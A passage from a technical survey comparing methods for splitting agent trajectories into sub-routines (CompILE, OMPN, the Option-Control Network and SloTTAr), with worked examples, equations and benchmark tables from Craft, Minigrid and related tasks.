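|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the boundary is at this step | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability that it is at this step or earlier | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Probability of belonging to the first segment | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability of belonging to the second segment | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The value for step 3 is 0.2 because that step belongs to the first segment only if the boundary is at step 4. On its second pass, the network multiplies its running summary at the four steps by 0, 0, 0.8 and 1, so nothing carries over from steps 1 and 2, and step 3 contributes at reduced strength. The code for the first segment is a similar blend. The model takes code scores from the last step of a segment, so here 80% comes from step 2 and 20% from step 3.

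The same probabilities weight the reconstruction loss, which is how the model learns where to move a boundary. Suppose the decoder gives the recorded action at step 3 a probability of 0.2 under the first code and 0.9 under the second. The loss for that step is $0.2 \times 1.61 + 0.8 \times 0.11$, or about 0.41. If the model raises the probability of a boundary at step 3 from 0.8 to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.26. Many small changes like this can sharpen the boundary.

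After training, CompILE can replace the soft masks with hard cuts. It uses the same network weights on every pass and ignores everything before the previous boundary. A model trained on episodes with three tasks can therefore process episodes with five by making two more passes.

The decoder has no memory, so it has only the current state and the code to indicate what the agent is trying to do. But the code is computed from the whole segment. In the running example, the code for steps 1 to 4 would depend on the pickup at the end, so even if it predicted the first step towards the key very well, that would not be evidence that the agent had already chosen the key. Later steps aren't available when the sub-routines run live, so Kipf and colleagues have to train a separate termination policy to recognise the end of a segment without them.

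### The prior on segment length

A flexible model can reconstruct actions well with a useless segmentation. It can cut after every step and choose a code for each action, or it can put the whole episode into one segment and leave the decoder to work out everything from the state. Kipf and colleagues use the Poisson prior to discourage both. For a segment of length $\ell = b_i - b_{i-1}$ it is

$$p(b_i \mid b_{i-1}) \propto e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^{\ell}}{\ell!},$$

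restricted to lengths that fit in the rest of the episode. They set $\lambda = 3$ in all experiments and found that the exact value made little difference.

At this setting, the prior protects much better against collapse into a single segment than against collapse into one-step segments. A segment covering all twelve steps of the running example has a prior probability of about 0.00006, compared with 0.168 for a segment of four steps. But a segment of one step has a probability of 0.149, nearly the same as a segment of four. The cap on the number of segments does more to prevent one-step segments, since three of them cannot cover twelve steps.

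In practice the prior acts even less directly. While boundaries are soft, the second segment has no exact starting point, so the model cannot evaluate the prior on that segment's length. Kipf and colleagues instead compute the penalty for the first boundary only and multiply it by $M$, on the assumption that all segments come from the same distribution. That would be a poor assumption for an agent that always starts with a long search and then makes several short moves.

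A more recent experiment shows that the single-segment collapse does happen. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a network with a gate that either keeps the current code or switches to a new one at each step. Their objective penalises the information in the codes but has no prior on segment length. When they trained the gate and the action predictor together, the model minimised this objective at most penalty strengths by switching once at the very start and keeping the same code to the end. When they trained the action predictor first and froze it, a range of penalty strengths produced switches that coincided with changes of subgoal. CompILE is a different network, but it also trains its segmentation and decoder together.

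### Results with three and five tasks

In the grid world, Kipf and colleagues trained CompILE on episodes with three tasks, either all "visit" or all "pick up". They then tested it on 1,024 new environments with three tasks and on others with five, and gave it the correct number of segments each time. One comparison model encoded the whole episode, without segmenting it, as a single vector of 32 continuous numbers, which could hold much more information than one of CompILE's discrete codes.

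In the "pick up" setting, CompILE found the boundaries reliably in episodes of both three and five tasks, and it reconstructed the actions almost perfectly. The model with a single code failed to reproduce complete episodes with five tasks. These results are good evidence that repeated passes help with longer episodes, but weaker evidence that CompILE can find the parts of a task, because the pickup actions mark the boundaries.

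The surprisal baseline is a simpler way to find boundaries. Kipf and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict each action from the current state and everything before it, then placed the $M-1$ boundaries at the actions to which it gave the lowest probability, since behaviour should become harder to predict when the agent starts something new. On the "pick up" task, this baseline found boundaries more consistently with five tasks than with the three it had trained on. Kipf and colleagues suspect that the network gave the fourth and fifth pickups low probability because no training episode had that many. If so, its boundaries partly reflected what was missing from its training data rather than how the agent's behaviour was organised.

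The idea is still used. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) places a boundary wherever the error in predicting the next action exceeds its average by a set margin, or where an external signal marks one. It then clears the predictor's memory and continues. Unlike the baseline for CompILE, this method does not need to be given the number of segments, but someone has to choose the margin.

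The reacher arm moves continuously and has no pickup action. The table shows how often each model put a boundary at exactly the right step, in the right order, and its boundary F1 at tolerance 0. All the models trained on episodes with three targets.

| Model | Exact accuracy, 3 targets | F1, 3 targets | Exact accuracy, 5 targets | F1, 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal baseline | 24.8% | 39.0 | 21.6% | 44.9 |
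| CompILE, discrete codes | 62.0% | 74.3 | 41.7% | 69.3 |
| CompILE, continuous codes | 45.2% | 59.3 | 28.7% | 56.4 |

CompILE is clearly better than the baseline, but with three targets it still puts nearly two in five boundaries at the wrong step. When the number of targets rises to five, its exact accuracy falls by 20 points, while its F1 falls by only five points. It therefore still finds most of the true boundaries, but often gives them the wrong place in the order. CompILE is prone to such shifts because each pass starts where the previous one ended.

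Performance also depends on the number of segments allowed and the temperature. With three targets, exact accuracy drops from 62.0% to 53.4% when the model is allowed four segments, and to 29.8% when it is allowed five. The model often puts the extra boundaries at the end of the episode, where they do little harm, but it sometimes splits a real segment. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1, which makes the choice of boundaries nearly discrete from the start of training, reduces accuracy to 40.9%.

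Kipf and colleagues also trained a version, z-CompILE, that receives the correct code for each segment during training but not the segment boundaries. In the reacher task, these labels are the targets in the order the arm touches them, much like a policy sketch. With three targets, z-CompILE's exact accuracy is 99.5%. When they repeated the experiment with continuous codes, the version trained with labels still reached 98.3% on five targets, and lower temperatures did not harm the versions trained with labels.

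Most of the gap between 62.0% and 99.5% seems to come from learning unsuitable codes rather than from an inability to place the cuts, since the soft masks and repeated passes can find almost every boundary once the codes have the right meaning. A decoder that has learned to move towards the red sphere predicts badly when the arm turns towards the blue one, so training favours a cut there. Without labels, a code might come to stand for something else, such as a direction of rotation, and the best cut for that code could be elsewhere.

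### What the codes stand for

CompILE's codes in the "pick up" task mostly stood for places, although its ten codes were enough to give each of the ten object types its own. Codes for places may have been easier for the decoder to use. To follow a code for "heart", the decoder has to find the heart in the grid and then a way around the walls, whereas with a code for "top left" it only has to head for that area and pick up what is there. Place was not the only thing that mattered, though, since the sub-policies also distinguished between objects that were close together.

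A label can fit everything in one episode and still be wrong about the code. Suppose code 7 covers the walk to a heart in the top left corner, and someone who looks only at that episode labels the code "fetch the heart". The segment boundaries are correct, but if the heart moves to the bottom right, the sub-policy for code 7 will probably still go to the top left and may pick up a different object. "Go to the top left" would be an accurate label for the code but a poor explanation of the planner. The planner's instruction names a type of object, so it goes to the top left only when the heart is there and follows the heart if it moves.

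Kipf and colleagues ran the sub-policy in many different environments, which shows what the decoder does with a code. Finding out what the original agent was responding to requires a separate test on that agent, such as moving the heart.

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) criticises CompILE's skills as redundant and tied to locations. Harvey and colleagues compared CompILE with their own method in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. They gave CompILE the actions, the correct order of the sub-tasks and the number of segments. Their F1 score counts a segment as found if it overlaps a reference segment by more than half. They computed the score once with a new pairing of codes and sub-routines for each episode, and once with a single pairing for the whole dataset.

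In a task of collecting only wood and stone, CompILE scored 100% with a new pairing for each episode and 94% with a single pairing. On a set of six goals that drew on five sub-routines, it scored 81% and 39%. CompILE's codes could describe each episode reasonably well, but the same code often meant different things in different episodes. The method of Harvey and colleagues had the same weakness, dropping from 81% to 47% on the same data.

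In Minecraft, CompILE did much worse. Its average intersection over union was 6%, against 31% and 38% for the rival method on two versions of the data. This measure is the number of time steps shared by a predicted and a true sub-routine, divided by the number covered by either. CompILE was poorly suited to this setting because the agent sees the world in first person and CompILE's decoder has no memory of what has gone out of view. Kipf and colleagues had left such environments to future work. Harvey and colleagues also had to convert the keyboard and mouse inputs into 2,385 separate actions to run CompILE.

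Codes for places can still help an agent learn. Kipf and colleagues gave a new agent the ten sub-policies as extra actions alongside the ordinary moves and rewarded it only for completing a whole list of tasks. It was the only agent in their comparison to learn the "pick up" version. Its success doesn't show that the codes represented objects, because the agent received the current instruction and could see the grid, so it could work out which place held the right object. But when Kobayashi and colleagues adapted CompILE to longer sequences of coloured locations, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot, its success rate stayed close to zero over a million episodes.

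## Reading segments off a layered memory with OMPN

The Ordered Memory Policy Network (OMPN) is a recurrent policy whose memory has several levels, with the higher levels intended for goals that last longer. Lu and colleagues train it to imitate recorded actions, then track how far up the memory each update reaches. An update that reaches the upper levels suggests that a sub-routine has ended. The segmentation therefore comes from the policy's own memory, whereas CompILE has a decoder without memory and uses a separate recognition model to infer the boundaries between segments.

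Lu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that builds a bridge. The top level holds "make bridge" for the whole episode, the middle level holds "get material" and the bottom level holds "get wood". Once the agent has the wood, only the bottom goal is finished, and "get material" supplies the next one, "get grass". Once it has the grass, "get material" is also finished, and both lower levels need new goals from the top.

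OMPN's design comes from work on language and logic. In *Ordered Memory*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2019) built a network that combines the parts of a nested expression into larger and larger units. OMPN instead starts with the whole task and breaks it down into parts.

### How the network rewrites its memory

The memory consists of $n$ slots, from $M_1$ at the bottom to $M_n$ at the top. At each step, OMPN encodes the observation as a vector $x^t$ and passes information upwards:

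$$C_i^t = F(C_{i-1}^t,\; x^t,\; M_i^{t-1}), \qquad C_0^t = x^t.$$

$C_i^t$ is an updated version of slot $i$, which takes account of the new observation and the updated slot below. The network also gives each slot a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, which Lu and colleagues interpret as the probability that the goal in that slot is complete. Rewriting should start at level $i$ if everything below it is complete and level $i$ itself is not:

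$$\hat\pi_i = (1-f_i)\prod_{j<i} f_j, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\hat\pi_i}{\sum_k \hat\pi_k}.$$

Suppose an OMPN with three slots processes the running example. The top slot holds the whole task, the middle slot "get through the locked door" and the bottom slot "fetch the key". With made-up scores, and $f_3 = 0$ because the whole task is unfinished, three of the steps might look like this:

| Step | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $\pi_1$ | $\pi_2$ | $\pi_3$ | Average level |
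|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, takes the key | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 7, walks to the door | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 9, opens the door | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 2.6 |

Information then flows down. For each slot below the top, the network generates new content $\hat M_i^t$ from the level above and the observation, and it blends three versions of the slot:

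$$M_i^t = \Big(\sum_{j<i}\pi_j\Big) M_i^{t-1} + \pi_i\, C_i^t + \Big(\sum_{j>i}\pi_j\Big)\hat M_i^t.$$

The first term keeps the old content, the second updates it and the third replaces it. At step 4, the top slot keeps 82% of its old content, 72% of the middle slot is updated content, and 90% of the bottom slot is new content from above. The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the scores.

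OMPN predicts the action from the bottom slot and the observation. Training by imitation alone does little to make it use the upper slots, and it can degenerate into rewriting only the bottom one. Lu and colleagues therefore add a "done" action after the last step of every episode and set its probability to the product of all the scores $f_i$. To predict this action correctly, the network has to mark every level as complete at the end of the episode and not before. Alignment accuracy was much worse without it. Removing the upward or the downward pass also lowered accuracy, and removing the upward pass lowered it more.

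### From rewrite levels to boundaries

To find boundaries, Lu and colleagues compute the average level $\sum_i i\,\pi_i$ at each step. The values below are made up for the running example and omit step 1, where OMPN always starts from the top.

| Step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

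In Craft, the segment boundaries are the $K$ steps with the highest values, where $K$ is the number of sub-routines. Here $K = 3$ gives steps 4, 9 and 12, which are the ends of the three segments. Setting $K = 2$ loses the boundary at the key, and $K = 4$ adds a spurious one at step 5.

In Dial, the robot arm moves smoothly and the level stays high for several steps around each boundary, so Lu and colleagues use a threshold halfway between the highest peak and the lowest valley (1.85 in the example). Each stretch above the threshold ends in a boundary, and the final step always counts as one. They keep the last $K$ boundaries.

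OMPN therefore uses the known number of sub-routines only after training, whereas CompILE uses it during training. But picking the top $K$ steps always produces $K$ boundaries, even for an agent that moves at random.

The slots also may not hold the goals their levels suggest. In the bridge illustration, the high rewrite happens on the first step of the new sub-routine. In Craft, the trained network switches earlier, when the bot is facing its target and about to act on it. OMPN rewrites its memory before predicting the action, so in the running example it would already have refilled the bottom slot when it predicted the pickup. It could still predict the pickup correctly, because the key is directly ahead.

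### Results in Craft and Dial

Lu and colleagues trained OMPN on 500 episodes of each of the three Craft tasks and on 1,400 Dial episodes. The table shows averages over five training runs, with the correct $K$ and a tolerance of 1 for F1.

| Model | Craft, whole map: alignment | F1 | Craft, window: alignment | F1 | Dial: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMPN, no sketch | 93 | 95 | 84 | 89 | 87 |
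| CompILE, no sketch | 86 | 97 | 54 | 57 | 45 |
| OMPN, with sketch | 97 | 98 | 72 | 83 | 82 |
| TACO, with sketch | 90 | – | 66 | – | 98 |

On the whole map, CompILE has a slightly higher F1 than OMPN. CompILE's cuts tend to be one step off, which is within the tolerance for F1 but lowers alignment accuracy. OMPN does clearly better in the window version, where the bot keeps an internal map and searches until its target appears, so a policy that imitates the bot needs memory.

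Sketches improve OMPN's segmentation only when the agent sees the whole map. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because they simply attach the sketch to the observation. TACO, designed to align sketches with trajectories, does much better on Dial.

Without a sketch, OMPN has no information about whether the bot is making an axe or a bed, which determines where the bot goes after getting wood. Lu and colleagues say that a cloned policy can't solve Craft without this information. OMPN still places the boundaries well, so it can detect the end of a sub-routine without information about what comes next. In Dial, none of Lu and colleagues' cloned policies earned the full reward. A network can evidently segment a task accurately without being able to carry it out, so good boundaries are weak evidence that it makes decisions the way the demonstrator does.

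The memory may not matter much to OMPN's actions. When the agent sees the whole map and is given a sketch, a network with no memory succeeds almost every time. OMPN's action layer also receives the observation directly, so in that setting it could predict most actions without the memory.

Lu and colleagues also gave OMPN the wrong $K$. All these episodes have four sub-routines, and the table shows boundary F1 without sketches.

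| $K$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft, whole map | 62 | 81 | 95 | 92 | 88 |
| Craft, window | 64 | 83 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Dial | 59 | 73 | 84 | 86 | 87 |

OMPN ranks the steps well. With $K = 2$ on the whole map, 93% of the boundaries it picks are correct, and the low F1 comes from the two boundaries it has no picks left for. Oddly, too large a $K$ scores best in the other two rows, but part of the effect seems to come from the double counting of matches described earlier. With $K = 6$ on the whole map, precision is 78%, but it could be at most 67% if each boundary were matched only once. Double counting also affects the main result for the window version, where OMPN has a precision of 97% and a recall of 82%. With one match per boundary, its F1 would be at most 82 instead of 89.

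In Dial, $K$ hardly matters above five, since the threshold finds only as many boundaries as there are peaks. Alignment accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. It is 57% at a fixed threshold of 0.2 (on a scale from the lowest level to the highest), 89% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.7. With the automatic rule, it is 87%.

### Behaviour as a tree of goals

*Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods*, the thesis that introduced OMPN's successor, states that treating behaviour as a tree assumes the agent executes only one skill at a time and finishes each skill it starts. OMPN builds similar assumptions into its update rule, because rewriting a slot also overwrites everything below it.

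The agent in the running example might break off its walk to the key to dodge a moving obstacle, then go back. If OMPN puts "dodge" in the bottom slot, it overwrites "fetch the key" and then has to recover that goal from a higher slot or from what it sees. The completion scores also don't distinguish abandoned goals from achieved ones, because rewriting can reach the middle level only if the bottom goal has a high score. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to explain why an agent failed, since they may be looking for the point at which it gave up.

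The tree helps when a goal must persist through many lower-level steps. In the window version of Craft, an upper slot can keep the target almost unchanged while the bot searches the map. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues repeated this experiment and got an alignment accuracy of 93.7% with three levels and 85.0% with two. They suggest that OMPN does well because its hierarchy resembles the structure of the Craft tasks. However, Lu and colleagues got 87% with two levels, 84% with three and 88% with four, differences no larger than the variation between training runs. The reference segmentation also only lists four sub-routines within one task, so two levels should be enough to represent it.

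A third level can add structure that the demonstrator doesn't have. In one bed-making episode, OMPN grouped "get wood" with the toolshed and "get grass" with the workbench. The bot only follows a list of four targets, which isn't divided into groups. The grouping is still sensible, since the bot twice collects a material and then works somewhere.

Even when a correct tree exists, training may not find it. Across several training runs on logical expressions, the earlier Ordered Memory network produced different trees for the same expression, all of them valid ways to compute the right answer, according to the thesis. The thesis adds that trees drawn by human annotators are not necessarily the best structure for a task.

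OMPN does much worse on Minigrid, although the three sub-routines of DoorKey would fit in two levels. Merging PICKUP and TOGGLE into a single delimiter action, as described earlier, raised F1 only modestly. With the three-level network, alignment accuracy rose from 62.1% to 70.8% on UnlockPickup but fell from 57.2% to 56.1% on DoorKey. The two-level network improved on both tasks, though its results varied widely between runs. The second delimiter therefore explains little of OMPN's difficulty. A more likely cause is that Minigrid generates a new layout for every episode. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that observations and actions within a sub-routine vary far more in Minigrid than in Craft, but they did not test this explanation separately.

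### The Option-Control Network

OMPN finds where a goal ends but doesn't label the goal. Its slots hold continuous vectors, so nothing marks two segments in different episodes as instances of the same sub-routine. The Option-Control Network (OCN) replaces the lower level with a set of separate small networks, called options, and a controller that selects among them.

Each option $i$ receives the observation and outputs a distribution over actions, $p^{o}_{i,t}$, and a probability $e_{i,t}$ that its sub-routine has finished. The controller outputs a weight $p^{c}_{t,i}$ for each option. OCN averages the finishing probabilities with the previous weights and blends the old choice with a new one:

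$$e_t = \sum_i p^{c}_{t-1,i}\,e_{i,t}, \qquad
p_t(a) = (1-e_t)\sum_i p^{c}_{t-1,i}\,p^{o}_{i,t}(a) + e_t\sum_i p'^{\,c}_{t,i}\,p'^{\,o}_{i,t}(a).$$

The primes mark the outputs after the controller has chosen again and the options have restarted. In the running example, if OCN predicts with high confidence at step 5 that "fetch the key" has finished, $e_5$ is close to 1 and nearly all of the action distribution comes from the newly selected option. A high $e_t$ therefore marks a boundary just before step $t$, and the controller's weights provide the label.

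The controller sends the options only these weights, so an option with two different jobs would get no signal about which one to do. Training therefore favours one job per option. In the thesis's Craft test with three sub-tasks (getting wood, iron and grass), each option run on its own succeeded at one sub-task in 95% to 98% of attempts and at the others in at most 7%. With only two options for the three sub-tasks, normalised mutual information between options and sub-tasks fell to about 0.4. Extra options did no harm, so a user needs to set only an upper limit on the number of kinds of sub-task.

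The controller also has to learn more slowly than the options. A temperature of 10 smooths the controller's choices early in training and weakens its training signal. Without this temperature, the options matched the sub-tasks much less closely.

The options can also be reused. In the thesis, options learned from pairs of sub-tasks were frozen, and a new controller was trained by reward on sequences of three sub-tasks. When the reward came only at the end, OCN reached an average return of about 0.7 out of 1, while CompILE and OMPN did poorly. A new controller could also combine options from two separately trained models.

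OCN's controller has a different starting state for each task, so its training uses the task identity of every demonstration, extra help that OMPN's version without sketches does not receive. OCN's labels also describe its own decisions more directly than OMPN's rewrite levels describe OMPN's, because the selected option produces the action. But the labels don't establish how the demonstrator decided, since OCN would learn the same options from agents A and B of the first section.

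## Grouping time steps into slots with SloTTAr

SloTTAr (Slot-based Transformer for Temporal Abstraction) processes all the steps of a trajectory at once, whereas CompILE and OMPN process them in order. It adapts slot attention, which divides an image into objects by making a fixed set of vectors, called slots, compete for its regions. In SloTTAr the slots compete for time steps, and each slot is meant to end up with one sub-routine.

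### Slot attention for images

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding the objects in a picture without labels. An image network first turns the picture into feature vectors, one for each small region. The slots start as random vectors. In each round, the model scores how well every slot matches every region, then divides each region among the slots using a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1. The slots compete in the sense that if one gets 90% of a region, only 10% is left for the others. In ordinary attention, each output's shares add up to 1 over the regions instead, so several outputs can concentrate on the same region while another region gets almost no weight.

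The model then updates each slot with the average of the regions it received and repeats the process, three times in the original experiments. This resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. A decoder produces a partial image and a mask from each slot, and training penalises the difference between the combined image and the original.

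On three collections of synthetic pictures, slot attention scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5 for grouping pixels by object, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A comparison network that produced its slots in a fixed order scored 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. Objects in a picture have no natural order, so a fixed order does not suit them. Slot attention draws the starting values of all slots from the same distribution, and swapping two slots at the start only swaps their results. Any slot can hold any object, and a user can add more slots after training.

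Much of the grouping seems to come from the competition between slots. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (2026) describes a version whose attention step has no learned parameters and only repeats this competition. It segmented photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset almost as well as the full model.

### From pixels to time steps

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that sub-routines resemble objects. The steps of "fetch the key" belong together and could appear in another task, much as the pixels of a cup could appear together in another scene. They also cite psychological research on "event files", which proposes that people store what they perceived and what they did in a single record.

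The comparison between sub-routines and objects is imperfect because only sub-routines have an order in time. A segment is also contiguous by definition, whereas an object can appear in two pieces when something stands in front of it. SloTTAr therefore changes how the original technique sets the slots' starting values and how it handles the masks.

The other argument for SloTTAr is that a model reading from left to right cannot revise an early boundary when later steps make it look wrong. This is a fair description of OMPN's rewriting but less so of CompILE, the model by Kipf and colleagues. CompILE scores a boundary at step 4 using nothing after step 4, but its softmax then compares that score with the scores of all later steps. Later evidence can therefore move the boundary, though it can't change the score for step 4.

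### The encoder and the slot update

SloTTAr's encoder turns the action and observation at each step into vectors, merges the two with a small network, and adds a code for the step's position in the sequence. A Transformer layer then mixes information across all the steps and produces one feature vector $h_t$ per step. The model adds a second, learned position code to each $h_t$.

Each of the $K$ slots starts from its own learned values $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ and some random noise $\epsilon_k$:

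$$\text{slot}_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k\,\epsilon_k.$$

One round of slot attention then consists of these operations:

1. Rescale the numbers in each slot to a standard range.
2. Score how well each step matches each slot, $M_{t,k} = \text{key}(h_t)\cdot\text{query}(\text{slot}_k)/\sqrt{D}$. Here "key" and "query" are learned linear maps, and $D$ is the size of a slot.
3. Divide each step among the slots, $A_{t,k} = e^{M_{t,k}}/\sum_j e^{M_{t,j}}$.
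4. Average the steps that each slot received, $u_k = \sum_t A_{t,k}\,\text{value}(h_t)\,/\sum_t A_{t,k}$, where "value" is a third linear map.
5. Blend $u_k$ into the old slot with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that sets how much of each number to keep.
6. Pass the slot through one more small network and add the output to it.

Suppose step 4 of the running example has scores of 2, 0.5 and 0 for three slots. The shares are then 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. If the first score rises to 3, the shares become 0.88, 0.07 and 0.04. The second and third slots lose part of the step although their scores haven't changed.

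In a 2021 workshop paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced the average in the fourth operation with a plain sum, which they found more stable and more accurate. With a sum, a slot that receives nine steps gets an update roughly three times as large as one that receives three, so the segment's length affects the slot directly. The later version uses the average again.

These operations don't keep a slot's steps together in time, so it is the decoder that produces contiguous segments. In the running example, steps 1 and 10 are both moves forward across open floor, so one slot could take a large share of both.

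### Decoding the slots

The decoder copies a slot's vector to every time step and combines it with the observation there. For each step, a second Transformer layer then produces a score for each possible action and one for how likely the slot's segment is to end there. The decoder does this for all slots in parallel.

Because this layer also mixes information between steps, the decoder can use observations that came after the action it is reconstructing. In a grid world, two successive observations often reveal the action between them. If the key is directly ahead at step 4 and gone at step 5, the agent must have picked it up. CompILE's decoder has only the current state and a code, so the code has to supply any other information needed to predict the action. SloTTAr's slots may need to supply less information, so training would push the model less strongly to give each sub-routine its own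 slot.

SloTTAr also can't act in an environment, because it relies on future observations that don't exist yet. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, as future work, training separate sub-policies on the discovered segments, with a controller to choose among them.

### From end positions to masks

A softmax over time turns the end scores of slot $k$ into a probability for each step. Write $F_k(t)$ for the probability that the slot's segment has ended by step $t$. The mask, which states how far step $t$ belongs to slot $k$, is

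$$m_k(t) = \big(1-F_k(t)\big)\,F_{k-1}(t), \qquad F_0(t)=1.$$

A step therefore belongs to slot 2 if slot 1 has ended and slot 2 has not. The model multiplies each slot's action scores by its mask and adds the results.

In the running example, suppose three slots end at steps 4, 9 and 12 with probability 1. The formula as written gives slot 1 only steps 1 to 3, because $F_1(4)$ is already 1. Slot 2 gets steps 4 to 8 and slot 3 gets steps 9 to 11. No slot can cover the last step, because every segment has ended by then with probability 1. Shifting the masks by one step fixes this and gives the expected segments, 1 to 4, 5 to 9 and 10 to 12.

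The formula has a second problem, which a shift doesn't remove. Nothing forces the ends to come in increasing order. Suppose four slots have ends at 4, 9, 6 and 12:

| Slot | End | Steps covered, formula taken literally | Steps covered, end step included | Steps covered under CompILE's rule, end step included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4–8 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| 3 | 6 | none | none | none |
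| 4 | 12 | 6–11 | 7–12 | 10–12 |

Slot 4 starts where slot 3 ends, but slot 2 extends past that point, so slots 2 and 4 both cover steps 7 to 9. In CompILE, a segment can begin only after all earlier boundaries, not just the previous one, so the masks sum to 1 at every step.

The masks can also overlap when the ends are in the right order but uncertain. Suppose that at some step $F_1 = 0.8$, $F_2 = 0.5$ and $F_3 = 0$. SloTTAr's masks are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, while CompILE's rule gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.

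Training may not correct an overlap between slots, because SloTTAr adds up their raw action scores before converting them to probabilities. Suppose one slot gives "forward" a score of 2 and each of the other four actions a score of 0. The probability of "forward" is then 65%. If two overlapping slots both give these scores, the total for "forward" is 4 and its probability rises to 93%. Where the agent did move forward, the overlap therefore lowers the reconstruction loss from 0.43 to 0.07. The near-perfect results on Craft suggest that the slots' ends are usually in order there, but a user who wants one segment per step should first check the masks for overlaps.

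### What a slot stands for

A slot in SloTTAr is a position in a sequence, rather than a blank container as in the original technique. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave each slot its own starting values so that slots could differ from the first round, and the mask formula always places slot 2 after slot 1. In DoorKey, slot 1 should hold "fetch the key" in every episode, but only because fetching the key always comes first. In Craft, slot 2 holds work at the workbench when the bot makes an axe and work at the toolshed when it makes a bed.

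The slot's number therefore can't show that two segments are instances of the same sub-routine. The slot's vector might, if workbench segments had similar vectors wherever they occurred. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe their sub-routines as a discrete set, but the vectors are continuous, so someone would have to cluster them across episodes to identify types of sub-routine. They evaluate only the boundaries and order of segments. Alignment accuracy numbers the reference segments from left to right, so it suits a model whose slots follow the same order.

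Separate starting values also limit the number of slots. Locatello and colleagues point out that models with learned values for each slot can't handle more slots after training than they had during training. SloTTAr trained with five slots has no starting values for a sixth, whereas CompILE can make another pass.

*Action-slot* (2023), a model that recognises what vehicles and pedestrians do in traffic videos, instead assigns each slot to one class of action. The slot predicts whether that class of action occurs in the video, so its meaning is the same in every video. But this requires labelled examples of every class.

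### Results with a fixed number of sub-routines

Every Craft episode has four sub-routines, and every episode of DoorKey and UnlockPickup has three. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues re-implemented CompILE and OMPN and trained them and SloTTAr on the same data. The table shows averages over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. F1 is calculated with a tolerance of 1.

| Task | Measure | CompILE | OMPN | SloTTAr |
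|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft, whole map | F1 | 83.1 (3.1) | 98.5 (0.2) | 99.8 (0.0) |
| | Alignment | 85.8 (0.5) | 97.3 (0.3) | 99.4 (0.3) |
| Craft, window | F1 | 70.7 (14.1) | 95.8 (0.7) | 80.5 (4.5) |
| | Alignment | 67.7 (16.8) | 93.7 (1.0) | 83.1 (3.9) |
| DoorKey | F1 | 73.9 (3.2) | 45.0 (14.0) | 91.7 (3.8) |
| | Alignment | 68.1 (3.0) | 57.2 (4.4) | 94.0 (1.0) |
| UnlockPickup | F1 | 66.0 (2.4) | 55.3 (5.8) | 92.7 (4.7) |
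| | Alignment | 64.1 (2.1) | 62.1 (7.8) | 92.6 (2.3) |

SloTTAr's lead on the two Minigrid tasks is much larger than the variation between runs. It is more impressive than the Craft result because every Minigrid episode has a new layout and the trajectories come from a trained network rather than a script. OMPN's score on the whole-map version of Craft already left little room for improvement.

All three models receive the number of sub-routines in these tasks. SloTTAr gets it from a histogram of sub-routine counts in the training data, where every trajectory has the same count. A halting loss then trains the model to use that many slots, as the next section describes. Without this information, SloTTAr no longer outperforms CompILE on DoorKey.

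The delimiter actions may also help explain the ranking on Minigrid, where OMPN scores lowest on both tasks and is the only one of the three models that doesn't receive the actions as input. A model that receives PICKUP and TOGGLE directly only has to learn that behaviour changes after them. But delimiter actions don't guarantee accurate segmentation, since SloTTAr's F1 is only 80.5 in the window version of Craft, where a USE action marks every boundary.

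The third level of OMPN's memory explains only part of its lead over SloTTAr in the window version. With two levels, OMPN's alignment accuracy falls almost to SloTTAr's, but its F1 is still 91.2, nearly 11 points above SloTTAr's. Carrying information forward from step to step might also help OMPN, but the experiments do not test this.

The scores for the older models depend on who trained them. On the whole-map version of Craft, Lu and colleagues measured an F1 of 97 for CompILE, compared with 83 in the SloTTAr paper, although the alignment accuracies are almost equal. CompILE's DoorKey result also changed between the two versions of the SloTTAr paper. In 2021 its F1 was 50.6 and SloTTAr's was 94.8, a gap of 44 points. After a larger search for good settings, the gap fell to 18 points, mostly because CompILE improved, so part of SloTTAr's original lead came from poor tuning of CompILE.

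The larger search also selected continuous codes for CompILE in every task, rather than the discrete codes that would label segments by kind. So none of the three models in the table assigns segments to kinds of sub-routine, and the comparison covers only where they place segment boundaries.

### How much the slots draw on the rest of the trajectory

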